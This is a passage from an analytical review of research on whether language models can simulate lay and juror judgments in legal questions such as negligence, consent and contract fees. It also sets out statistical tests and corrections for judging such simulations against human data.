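For the original negligence study, Jaeger recruited 99 Americans online to act as jurors in four short cases. In each, a company had decided against a precaution that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury. One company bought ordinary trucks for hauling chemicals instead of trucks with reinforced sides, and the plaintiff was burned in an accident. Participants learned whether 10% or 90% of others in the company's position would have taken the precaution, and whether it was worth its cost.

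Jaeger defined "worth its cost" by the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Reinforced trucks would have saved an expected $50,000 in accident costs, so they were worth buying in the version where they cost an extra $25,000 but not in the version where they cost $75,000.

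Jaeger combined each participant's verdict and confidence into a score from 0 (certainly not negligent) to 21 (certainly negligent). The average was 15.3 when 90% of others would have taken the precaution and 10.3 when only 10% would have, a difference of 5.0 points. The score was only 1.1 points higher when the precaution was worth its cost than when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants seemed to judge the companies mainly by what others would have done.

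The models also gave more weight to what others do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. With personas, their scores rose by 9.7 points on average when the precaution was common and by 4.4 points when it was worth its cost. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted more to how common the precaution was. Arbel takes this as a sign that models have learned how people actually judge carelessness, because legal textbooks stress costs and benefits and treat custom only as evidence of what is reasonable. But Jaeger cites scholars who say that American courts seldom apply the Hand formula and almost never mention it to juries. So the models could also have learned from legal texts to focus on ordinary conduct.

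The models' reaction to cost is more worrying. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or that people do care about cost but Jaeger's study was too small to show it. A second experiment by Jaeger makes the second explanation unlikely. It had 111 participants and a much larger contrast, with the precaution costing either a ninth of the expected loss or nine times that loss. Cost still had no detectable effect, and the small difference in average scores (0.2 points) was in the wrong direction. Jaeger's statistics imply that the true effect in that experiment was probably no more than about one point. The two experiments could have missed a small effect, but are unlikely to have missed one of 4.4 points. A lawyer who relied on the models might therefore emphasize how cheap the precaution was, even though this argument had little effect on people.

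In the same experiment, the effect of what others do fell from 5.0 points to 3.0. The models' effect of 9.7 points was therefore two to three times the human effect, depending on the experiment used for comparison.

Without personas, the models' scores rose by 6.8 points for cost and 8.5 for common practice. Adding personas brought the effect of cost closer to the human result but moved the effect of common practice further from it.

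### Consent: lies about the product and lies about the terms

The consent study comes from Sommers (2020), *Commonsense Consent*. A customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the product is. In the other, the assistant lies only about the points, which the customer will not receive. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the lie mattered to the customer and whether the customer had consented to the purchase.

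They thought that the lie about the points mattered more (6.3, compared with 5.5 for the lie about the product), but they also saw more consent in that version (4.7, compared with 3.7). This is paradoxical, because one would expect a lie that matters more to undermine consent more. Perhaps people feel that a customer who received the product as described did agree to the purchase, even though the shop lied about the points.

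The models, playing 202 personas, reproduced both halves of this paradox on average. Seven of the eight attributed more consent when the lie was about the points, and seven treated that lie as more important. Arbel calculates that at least seven of eight models would agree with people by chance only 3.5% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, but their developers train them on much of the same text, so seven matches are weaker evidence than it implies.

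Arbel also argues that a model reciting legal doctrine would have given the opposite answer, since a lie about something important to the victim normally invalidates consent. But American law is less uniform, and Arbel's footnotes cite a leading summary of tort law under which consent is ineffective if someone obtained it by lying about the essential character of the act. A model could have learned from such texts that lies about the nature of a thing are especially damaging to consent.

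### Right direction, wrong size

With personas, the models' effects compare with people's as follows:

| Change in the case | Effect on people | Effect on models | Models' effect divided by people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution is common instead of rare (negligence, 0–21) | 5.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Precaution is worth its cost (negligence, 0–21) | 1.1, not significant | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Lie is about the points instead of the product (importance, 1–7) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
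| Lie is about the points instead of the product (consent, 1–7) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than at estimating how much it matters. This is a fair summary except for cost in the negligence cases, which strongly affected the models' judgments but had little effect on people's. The same was true of the reporting delay in the sexual-assault experiment.

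No single correction would fix these errors. Halving every effect would bring the common-practice effect closer to the human one, but it would also shrink the consent effect, which was already only a third of the human one. A model's success on one legal question is also weak evidence that it will do well on another. Mistral Medium came closest to human judgments on negligence, while Grok-4-Fast came closest on consent.

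Models can also get the direction of an effect right but give the wrong answer to the question a court would ask. When the lie was about the points, people's average consent rating was 4.7, above the middle of the scale, but the models' average was 2.4. A judge asking whether ordinary people would say the customer had consented would get a weak yes from people and a clear no from the models. Arbel suspects that developers' safety training makes models strict about anything involving consent, but the study could not test this. Personas did not correct the low consent ratings, but they made the models' importance ratings less extreme, cutting the share of top ratings for the lie about the points from 73% to 42%.

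### Hidden fees: do models answer like consumers or lawyers?

Arbel's third replication examined the ratings themselves instead of how they change. The original study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers, describes a consumer who discovers a $2.99 fee charged on every payment. The seller had promised, in person and on a flyer, that there would be no fee, but the fine print allows one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers surveyed both laypeople and respondents from Harvard and Yale Law Schools, so Arbel could check which group's answers were closer to the models' answers.

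All eight models rated the fee as more enforceable than consented to, and more consented to than fair. Laypeople and lawyers both ranked the three in the same order, so the order cannot show whose views the models reflect. But laypeople saw more consent in the fine print than lawyers did and were more confident that a court would enforce it.

With personas, five of the eight models were closer overall to laypeople, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the lawyers. Chance would produce about the same split. The models agreed well with laypeople on enforceability, fell about halfway between the two groups on consent, and rated the fee less fair than laypeople did. Arbel also reports that 23 of the 24 average ratings (three per model) were within one standard deviation of the lay average. This test is lenient because a standard deviation measures how much individuals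 disagree, so an average can be well off and still pass.

Personas moved the models' average answer about 0.3 points closer to that of laypeople on each of the three questions, and six of the eight models moved closer overall. This small but useful improvement fits the idea that models answer more like experts by default, though the change across all models is only just statistically significant.

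### The Duke study

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested a wider range of questions without personas. The Duke University researchers surveyed 500 people online on 25 quantities that might matter in a legal dispute, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the participants gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. The researchers then took 26 models from 2024 or 2025, made by six developers, and asked each one 20 times for the reasonable amount.

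For some quantities, such as the acceptable delay to a building project, the models' answers were hard to distinguish from people's. For 19 of the 25, they were systematically higher or lower, usually by a moderate amount. Patel and colleagues draw particular attention to these median answers:

| Quantity judged reasonable | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
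| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on an ex-employee working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

The researchers conclude that models track human judgments fairly well and that none of the models' averages differed wildly from the human ones. That conclusion is too generous, because the limit on how long the government could detain an immigrant was nine times as long in the models' answers as in people's.

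They also suggest that the models favour governments and companies. Alternatively, the models may sometimes have answered with the law instead of an opinion. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport somebody after a final removal order, which matches the models' median answer. Nearly all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, the period California law presumes to be reasonable. The prompt encouraged such answers by asking for a "legally reasonable" quantity. People received the same wording, but most would not know the statutes.

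Existing rules cannot explain the low figure for car safety, so the models may also favour companies somewhat. But other answers point the opposite way. Compared with people, the models would let a city charge less for a demonstration permit and would tolerate fewer data breaches at technology companies.

The models usually agreed with one another more than people did. The researchers report the typical distance of an answer from the median for 22 quantities. By this measure, the models' answers were closer together than people's on 13, equally spread on four and further apart on five. Deportation was one of the five, with a typical distance of 60 days for the models and eight for people. The overall pattern resembles the narrow spread in simulated surveys, although the researchers did not use personas here, and personas might have made the answers differ more.

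Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and people with degrees. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with everyone else, and the other gaps were smaller. The researchers report that all these gaps are statistically significant, but their test used thousands of randomly generated pairs of respondents, which exaggerates the amount of data. The finding is also tentative because the human groups differed detectably on only three of the 25 questions.

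The Duke study and Arbel's both found that models are often roughly right but unreliable on exact amounts. The slight lean towards graduates also fits Arbel's finding that personas pull models away from a more expert default. However, the Duke researchers did not vary the facts of a case, so their results do not test Arbel's main claim that models react to the same facts as people. Neither study covers the models of late 2026.

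### Describing people or setting a standard

Legal scholars disagree about what "reasonable" means, and the usefulness of an accurate simulation depends on which meaning is right. On the descriptive view, it refers to what people actually do or think, so an accurate simulation would be evidence on the legal question itself, much as a survey would be. On the normative view, it refers to how people ought to behave, whether or not most do. Learned Hand took this position in a 1932 judgment, writing that some precautions are so important that leaving them out is inexcusable even if everybody does it. The Hand formula is one way to set such a standard, and other scholars would base it on equal freedom or on care for others. If the normative view is right, even a perfect simulation of public opinion could not show that a company had behaved reasonably.

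Many scholars favour an account of reasonableness that combines what people usually do with what they ought to do, and ordinary people seem to as well. Jaeger describes a 2018 study by Kevin Tobia in which people's estimates of a reasonable quantity usually fell between the average and the ideal. In one of Jaeger's own experiments, participants learned that nobody else in the company's position would have taken the precaution, yet their average negligence score was near the middle of the scale. So even a descriptive question about what people find reasonable involves their views of what is right. Researchers who want to answer it should ask the model to predict people's judgments of reasonableness rather than their common behaviour, since the two may differ.

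Arbel sorts legal tests by how much simulated lay judgments could help in applying them. They could help most in deciding whether an advertisement would mislead consumers, because that is mainly a question of fact. Constitutional limits on searches exist partly to protect people from the majority, so majority opinion should carry little weight in applying them. Negligence, consent and the interpretation of contracts fall in between.

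Even for a descriptive test, the average opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. Judge Wood could decide the Pepsico case without a jury only if reasonable people could not have disagreed, which depends on the spread of opinion. Models that nearly all answer "24 hours" would make disagreement look rarer than it is. A judge who trusted them might decide a question that would have divided a jury.

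Accuracy also cannot settle which of the defendant's traits the reasonable person should share. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg gave people 11 fictional cases, including one about a woman who shoots her abusive husband, and asked them to rate possible standards from 0 to 100. A generic reasonable person averaged 68, while standards that included one of the defendant's demographic traits, such as "a reasonable woman", averaged 55. Many ratings were near 0 or 100, which suggests strong disagreement. Giving a model a persona does not resolve this disagreement, because the persona describes the person making the judgment, while the legal dispute is about the imaginary person to whom the defendant is compared.

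Arbel answers the normative objection by arguing that a simulation can serve as a reference point without deciding the case. Judges often write that "no reasonable person" would think something, as if they were reporting a fact. If a simulation suggests that many people do think it, a judge may still rule the other way, but would have to openly defend the ruling as a choice about what the law should require. Scholars who reject public opinion as a guide could also use simulations to check whether people would understand a new standard, since a rule that nobody understands cannot guide behaviour.

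This is the most persuasive case for the method, because under it judges should be honest but need not follow the majority. Critics could answer that a majority view already has too much influence. Feminist scholars have argued that the supposedly neutral reasonable person was often a reasonable man, and Arbel accepts that models tend to favour common opinions over those of minorities.

The larger difficulty is that the reference point must be accurate. In Arbel's own consent study, the average participant thought the customer had consented when the lie was about the points. A judge who ruled the same way would have seemed to be overriding public opinion if the models' answers had been used to measure it.

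## How to test whether a simulation is accurate enough

A test of accuracy has to start from what the user needs the simulation to get right and the largest error they could accept. A lawyer choosing between two opening statements needs the simulation to rank them correctly, while a judge who wants to know how many people would call a fee fair needs an accurate percentage.

The acceptable error in conviction rates is small, because an error of ten points for individual jurors can grow to 23 points for majorities on a jury of twelve. The human sample also has to be large enough to detect an error that small. With 100 mock jurors, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and narrowing it to three points takes about 1,000. A simulation should pass only if the whole margin of error around the difference between its conviction rate and the human rate lies within the acceptable range.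 Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a test with a small human sample will often miss a large error.

### Averages and spread

To test an average, the researcher should calculate the signed error separately for each version of a case, so that opposite errors can't cancel. The size of this error matters more than its statistical significance. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins' averages differed significantly from people's on 105 of 164 outcomes, but that count would probably have been higher with more participants. The typical gap of 0.35 standard deviations depends much less on sample size.

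The simplest way to compare spread is to divide the simulated standard deviation by the human one. Within a demographic group, a ratio below 1 means flattening. But even when the ratio is 1, the two distributions can have different shapes. Suppose four mock jurors rate the probability of guilt at 20, 20, 80 and 80, and four synthetic jurors rate it at 8, 50, 50 and 92. Both sets average 50 and have a standard deviation of about 30, but the mock jurors form two opposed camps, while half of the synthetic jurors are undecided.

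Measures of the distance between two distributions can detect this. The Wasserstein distance is how far the answers must move, on average, to turn one set into the other. Here it is 21 points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the shares of each set at or below the same rating. Here it is 25 percentage points. For example, three-quarters of the synthetic jurors give a rating of 50 or less, compared with half of the mock jurors.

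Two samples of people would also differ a little. Jamie Cummins, in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured this difference by repeatedly splitting 85 people into random halves. On a questionnaire about whether people get what they deserve, the Wasserstein distance averaged 5% of the scale's length between the halves and 19% between people and simulated samples.

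A simulation can match human answers on each question separately and still produce respondents with unrealistic combinations of answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) therefore compares whole sets of answers. It scales the distance so that 1 means the simulated respondents are as close to the human respondents as another human sample would be. In a jury study, such a test could catch synthetic jurors who convict while rating guilt at 20, even if the conviction rate and the distribution of ratings both matched the human data.

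Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish simulated respondents from real ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and a 68-question survey about work. A simple classifier separated the models' answers from the employees' almost perfectly. This test is much stricter than asking readers whether an answer looks human, and failing it matters only to users who need realistic individuals.

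### Treatment effects, individuals and juries

For a treatment effect, the researcher should first check the direction and then the size, in the units of the response scale. Guessing gets the direction right about half the time, so a few correct predictions prove little. The test should also include changes to the case that don't affect people's judgments. A model that responds to every change may do well on the real effects but still be useless for identifying which changes affect people.

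Explanations of an effect also need to be checked against human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė looked for indirect effects, in which one attitude influences an outcome through another. The models produced significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where people showed none. Sun and colleagues used this kind of analysis to explain their models' guilt ratings, so their explanations would need a similar check.

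Accurate predictions about individuals don't guarantee accurate estimates of treatment effects. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, describe digital twins that predicted individuals well in 11 behavioural-economics experiments but reproduced only about half of the effects. Even small errors can distort an effect if they differ in direction between conditions. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly, but an analysis based on those labels was still off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

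When the target is one person's answer, that person's own consistency sets a realistic upper limit, and a simple guess sets the lower one. A fair score places the simulation between them:

(simulation's accuracy − guess's accuracy) / (retest accuracy − guess's accuracy).

On this score, the interview simulations in Park and colleagues' rerun with Claude Opus 5.5 were halfway between the two limits, while the demographic personas had been only 5% of the way from the lower limit to the upper. Hullman and colleagues report that the digital twins in the economics experiments were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a simple guess would have been.

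Jury studies would need to question the same mock jurors twice to estimate how accurately a perfect model could predict their ratings. Harrington and Stillwell collected one rating from each participant, so their data can't be used to estimate this upper limit.

Testing a simulation against the verdicts of whole juries takes the most participants, because each jury of 12 people produces only one verdict. Estimating a conviction rate to within ten points takes about 100 juries, or 1,200 people. A partial test that needs fewer people compares how often simulated and human jurors in the minority change their votes.

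### Why mean absolute error misleads

Mean absolute error is popular because it reduces a comparison to one number, but it can rank a useless simulation above a perfect one. Suppose that jurors' ratings Y follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A program that ignores the jurors and always answers μ has an average error of

E|Y − μ| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

Now take a simulator that reproduces the human distribution perfectly but, like any simulator without further information, can't tell which juror will give which rating. It draws its answer Ŷ at random from the same bell curve. The difference Y − Ŷ has a mean of zero and a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 · σ and the average error is

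E|Y − Ŷ| = √2 · σ√(2/π) ≈ 1.13σ.

The perfect simulator's error is √2 times the constant answer's, or about 41% larger, even though the simulator matches the average, spread and shape exactly and the constant answer matches only the average.

In Harrington and Stillwell's study of confessions, the mock jurors' ratings were on average 2.03 points from the mean. A simulator whose ratings nobody could tell from a second sample of people would have a mean absolute error of about 2.87 (2.03 × √2). GPT-4.1's error was 2.52, so a ranking by this measure would put it ahead of that simulator. Only a simulation that doesn't reproduce human disagreement, or one that has a lot of information about each juror, could get its error down to 2.03.

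Knowing the jurors' demographics would change this only slightly. If demographics accounted for 8% of the variance, as in the murder-trial study that Bornstein describes, a perfect simulator that used them would still score about 2.75.

The bell curve is an approximation, since ratings can't go below 0 or above 10. The factor is between 1 and 2, depending on the shape of the distribution. It would be 1 if every juror answered either 0 or 10, and 1.33 if the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, which would put the perfect simulator at 2.71. GPT-4.1 would do worse than the perfect simulator only if the factor were below 1.24, which would require quite polarised jurors. Anyone with the individual ratings can avoid the approximation by calculating the average gap between all pairs of jurors.

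Squared error has the same weakness, and a formula shows where it comes from. If b is the signed error of the average, s is the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one, and r is the correlation between simulated and human answers across people, then

mean squared error = b² + σ²(1 + s² − 2rs).

For a given correlation r, the error is lowest when s, the simulation's spread as a fraction of the human spread, equals r. With a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues' twins achieved, the simulation with the lowest error would have only a fifth of the human spread. A builder who adjusts the prompt or settings to minimise this error is therefore likely to make the simulated answers less varied than the human ones.

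This happened in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026), which gave four models detailed profiles of Europeans from a 2024 survey and compared the simulated attitudes to AI with the real ones on a scale from 1 to 4. The table below shows the results for general attitudes, which were measured for 10,935 people. Its first row comes from applying the formula to the paper's figures.

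| Source of the answers | Mean squared error | Ratio of standard deviations | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human average, used for everyone | 0.335 | 0 | Not reported |
| Random forest trained on other people's answers | 0.246 | 0.48 | 0.229 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.292 | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.335 | 0.78 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.364 | 0.85 | 0.119 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.627 | 1.33 | 0.250 |

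GPT-4.1 mini predicted individuals' answers less accurately than a program that predicts the average answer for everyone, but its distribution of answers was the closest to the human one. Claude predicted individuals best among the language models, but its answers had little more than half the spread of the human answers. Grok's result shows that more spread isn't always better. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues don't combine such measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and a good result on one measure can't make up for a bad result on another that the user needs.

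### Simple baselines

A simulation's score is hard to interpret without a simple method's score on the same task. In the European survey, the same calculation shows that all four language models predicted individuals' views on specific workplace uses of AI, such as automated dismissal, less accurately than using the average human answer for everyone. Without that baseline, the models might have looked modestly successful, because their predictions had weak but positive correlations with the real answers, between 0.29 and 0.37.

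Jury researchers should at least compare the simulation with the group average and with a regression on demographics. A regression is a formula, fitted to other people's answers, that predicts a rating from facts such as age, sex and party. If it predicts as well as a language model given the same facts, the language model has added nothing to what those facts already predict.

A baseline can also be a statistical method fitted to human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored simulations from 0 to 1 on how well they preserved six properties of the human data, such as distributions and correlations. The best of the 37 models scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, which copies the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions, scored 0.82 when fitted to other respondents' answers. The real answers of the people the models were imitating scored 0.89.

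These comparisons somewhat favor the statistical methods, which were trained on human answers to the same questions. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues accept this and treat their baseline as a reference for how much anyone could predict from the profiles. A lawyer with a new case has no such answers, so a fairer baseline for that use is the average result in similar past cases or an experienced lawyer's forecast.

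### Cases the model has already read

If a model's training data included a published experiment, its answers may match the results because it memorized them. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people, only one of which tested the models on new material.

One way to check whether a model already knows an experiment's result is to ask for it. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. The study flagged the paper if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published result. A researcher could do the same with Fraser and colleagues' sexual-assault experiment before simulating it. The check can flag a result the model doesn't know, because many effects in psychology are small and a reasonable guess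 may land close to the true one. It can also miss a result that the model has absorbed but can't recite.

Tests on new cases are more reliable than tests on published ones, which the model may have memorized. The researcher writes a case, collects human answers and runs the simulation before publishing anything. If the simulation is much less accurate on new cases than on comparable published ones, memorization probably contributed to its accuracy on the published cases.

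Hullman and colleagues describe an alternative that works even when the model has memorised the material. The researcher lists every version of a case that matters, such as all combinations of five charges, four kinds of evidence and three defendants, and collects human answers for a random selection. The researcher uses some of these answers to choose the prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. Because the selection is random, the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for the whole list, but it may not hold for cases outside it.

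### When changing one fact changes others

In a human experiment, the participants exist before the researcher assigns them a version of the case, so random assignment makes the groups alike on average. A model, however, fills in details that the prompt leaves out, and those details may differ between versions.

Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, play a customer who sees one of 40 grocery products. When they raised the price, the model also treated the price the customer had paid last time and the price of a competing product as higher. The simulated customers were most likely to buy at mid-range prices, whereas the 991 real people who answered the same questions bought less as the price rose.

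In a jury simulation, changing one detail of a case could also change what the model assumes about other details. If the defendant is described as a dentist instead of a landscaper, the model may assume a better lawyer or a cleaner record. That isn't necessarily an error, because human jurors may assume these things too. But it is certainly an error if the model changes its assumptions about the juror, such as their politics, because a person's politics can't depend on which version of a case they read.

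Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, test for such changes with negative controls, which are questions about traits that the experiment can't affect, such as race, citizenship or party. The model reads one version and answers such a question in a separate branch of the conversation. For a trait with possible values z, the difference between versions 1 and 0 is

½ Σ |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 0)|, summed over all values of z.

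A result of 0 means that the simulated people have the same mix of values for that trait in both versions, and 1 means that the two versions have no values in common. Lin and colleagues found substantial differences with most of the models they tested. With 30 runs per version and a trait that splits evenly between two values, chance alone produces a difference of about 0.10 on average, so the right baseline is the difference between two batches of runs on the same version.

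Specifying more about the person can help, depending on which details are added. In the survey experiments, adding region, income, education and marital status made the differences larger for several models. Adding religion and answers to questions about the topic then reduced them. For a synthetic juror in a case that depends on police testimony, specifying an opinion of the police would probably help more than specifying an income bracket.

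Extra details can make a simulation less accurate, because the model may give them too much weight. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. In another test, the researchers added personal traits one step at a time, and the model's error fell at first and then rose.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. They tell it that each customer sees one price drawn at random from a stated range, and ask it to predict what customers will do. This reduced the error by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model.

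*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) treats a model's awareness of the experiment as a source of bias, but keeping a model unaware is difficult. Given the instructions from 576 published simulations, six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, correctly identified the experiment's purpose in 65.2% of cases.

The advice to tell the model an experiment's purpose may not carry over from pricing experiments to jury experiments. People expect higher prices to reduce sales, so a model that produces the expected result will be right. In an experiment on the defendant's race, stating the purpose might make the simulated effect too small or too large. Researchers can test prompts with and without the purpose on cases they have set aside, and see which results are closer to people's judgments.

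### Wording, settings and the best of many set-ups

A simulation's result can also change with choices that seem unimportant. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showing that models' survey answers depend on the order and labelling of the options. In a jury simulation, an easy check is to swap the order of "guilty" and "not guilty" in the prompt.

Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the personal details and the number of questions per prompt, to measure the effect of these choices. The simulations were meant to reproduce the correlation between belief in a just world and racial preference, which was 0.26 among the real people. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18,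 and lowering it to 0.5 reduced the correlation to zero.

Some of this variation is noise, since 85 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. When Cummins used half of the people to predict the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, almost the same as the simulations' 0.26. However, the range was just as wide among set-ups with a temperature of zero, where repeated runs should hardly vary.

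Cummins also repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' silicon-sampling study with 500 people and 66 set-ups. Cummins measured how closely the simulated associations between traits and political views matched the human ones. Argyle and colleagues' simulated sample had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Among the 53 set-ups that produced usable data, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so another team making equally defensible choices could have concluded that the simulation was much less accurate.

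Some choices matter less. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues changed the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for three of their models with little effect. But a researcher can only find out which choices matter by testing several, and should report all the results.

The most tempting mistake is to report only the best-performing set-up. Cummins chose the set-up that came closest to the human correlation in a random half of the 85 people, where it was off by only 0.003. In the other half, it produced a correlation of −0.02, compared with 0.36 for the humans. The same procedure worked much better with the 500 people in the political study, where the chosen set-up's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Testing a set-up on data that wasn't used to choose it protects against false confidence, but choosing a good one requires a reasonably large human sample.

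Success on one task is also a poor predictor of success on another. The set-up that did best in the political study had done worse than about three-quarters of the others on the first task. Updating the model changes the set-up, so a trial consultant who relies on a simulation should keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them after every update.

### Unlimited simulated answers

Significance tests assume that data are scarce, so a researcher who can generate answers for almost nothing can make nearly any difference significant. Suppose a model rates guilt one point higher out of 100 for one version of a case, and its ratings have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the difference is 10√(2/n), where n is the number of answers per version. With 100 answers each, the difference is well within the range of chance. With 10,000, it is seven standard errors from zero, even though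 the model is the same and the extra answers add no evidence about people.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers based on how closely the model has matched human answers to similar questions. The match varied widely between models and topics, and was much worse for school mathematics questions than for questions about social opinions.

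A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, so a simulation with a signed error of b is roughly as accurate as asking σ²/b² people. In the Sun experiment, the models' conviction rate was 28 points too low, which is roughly the error to expect from asking three mock jurors, however many answers the models give. Their mean guilt rating was about five points too high, which makes it about as accurate as asking 20 to 40 mock jurors. Corrections based on human data can raise these equivalent sample sizes.

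### Held-out cases, subgroups and a fixed plan

When a lawyer wants to use a simulation on a case that nobody has tested, the relevant evidence is how many different cases it has worked on. A thousand mock jurors who read the same transcript count as only one case. Researchers should therefore set aside whole cases, not just some of the jurors, and keep them out of every decision about prompts and models.

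A test should also measure accuracy separately for each group. Mean absolute error is especially misleading for comparing groups, because it is higher for groups whose members disagree more. In Harrington and Stillwell's study, GPT-4.1's error was 2.61 for women and 2.44 for men. But by the √2 rule, a perfect simulator would have had an error of about 3.04 for women and 2.67 for men, because the women's own ratings varied more. Comparing the groups' signed errors avoids this problem, as in the same study's comparison of political parties.

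If ratings vary as much as they did in the confession study, such comparisons require about 200 people in each of the two groups just to estimate the gap in human ratings to within half a point.

Another useful check is to change one trait in a persona and compare the shift in the model's answers with the real difference between groups. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed an employee's role between manager and non-manager, the models' answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. For education, the shift was 0.33, compared with 0.44 among people. These results are better than those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations exaggerated political differences. They are a reason to test each trait separately instead of assuming that models always stereotype.

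These tests work only if the researcher sets the rules first. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed their measures, comparisons and weights before prompting any model. A plan for a jury simulation should name the target, the human data, the acceptable error and the set-ups to try. It should also say how to treat refusals, because dropping them can make a set-up look better than it is. The checks below can form the core of such a plan.

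| Check | Purpose | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error for each version of the case | Accuracy of averages | The margin of error around the gap extends beyond the acceptable error |
| Ratio of standard deviations and distance between distributions | Accuracy of the spread | The simulation is clearly further from people than a second human sample would be |
| Direction and size of effects, including changes that don't affect people | Accuracy of treatment effects | Wrong direction, unacceptable size, or a clear effect where people show none |
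| Comparison with simple baselines and people's retest consistency | Accuracy for individuals | No better than the group average or a regression on demographics |
| New, unpublished cases | Detecting memorised results | Accuracy is much lower than on published cases |
| Questions about traits the case can't change | Detecting jurors who change between versions | Answers differ more between versions than between repeated runs of one version |
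| Other wordings, settings and model versions | Robustness | The conclusion changes |
| Cases kept out of all earlier choices | Detecting a set-up that won by luck | The chosen set-up exceeds the acceptable error |
| Signed error for each subgroup | Detecting stereotyping | The gap between groups is clearly wider or narrower than among people |

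## Correcting simulated answers with human data

Researchers can measure a simulation's error by comparing its answers with real people's, then subtract that error. This gives a valid estimate even when the model is badly biased, but it requires human answers to the same case, and demographic personas add little information beyond those answers. Researchers can also train the model on human answers to reduce its errors before any correction.

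### Why a good record is not enough

Hullman and colleagues argue that even if a model has reproduced published results very well, this does not justify using it instead of people in a new study. They draw on Ludwig and colleagues, who set out two conditions under which the replacement would be safe.

One condition is that the model's training data contained none of the cases being studied. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to use cases written after training ended.

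The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to what the researcher is studying. For example, if a model rates guilt two points too high for conservative jurors and two points too low for liberal ones, the estimated gap between the groups is off by four points. A researcher can rule this out only by collecting human answers in the new study, and then there is little reason to use the model's answers instead.

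Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the study. Exploratory work looks for ideas worth testing, while confirmatory work tests them.

| Strategy | What has to be true | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Check the model against past studies, then use it instead of people | The training data did not include the cases, and the model's errors are unrelated to the features under study | Exploratory work only |
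| Simulate first, then run the study on people | The simulation picks out promising ideas better than chance | Exploratory work, with the human study as the confirmation |
| Correct the simulation with a calibration sample | The sample represents the target population and judges the same case, and nobody trained the model on its answers | Confirmatory work |

### How the correction works

The best-known correction method is prediction-powered inference. The builder simulates answers for many profiles from the population, measures the average gap between human and simulated answers in the calibration sample, and adds the two:

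corrected average = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)].

Here f is the model's answer for a profile, X̃ⱼ is one of the N profiles without a human answer, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the profile and answer of one of the n people in the calibration sample.

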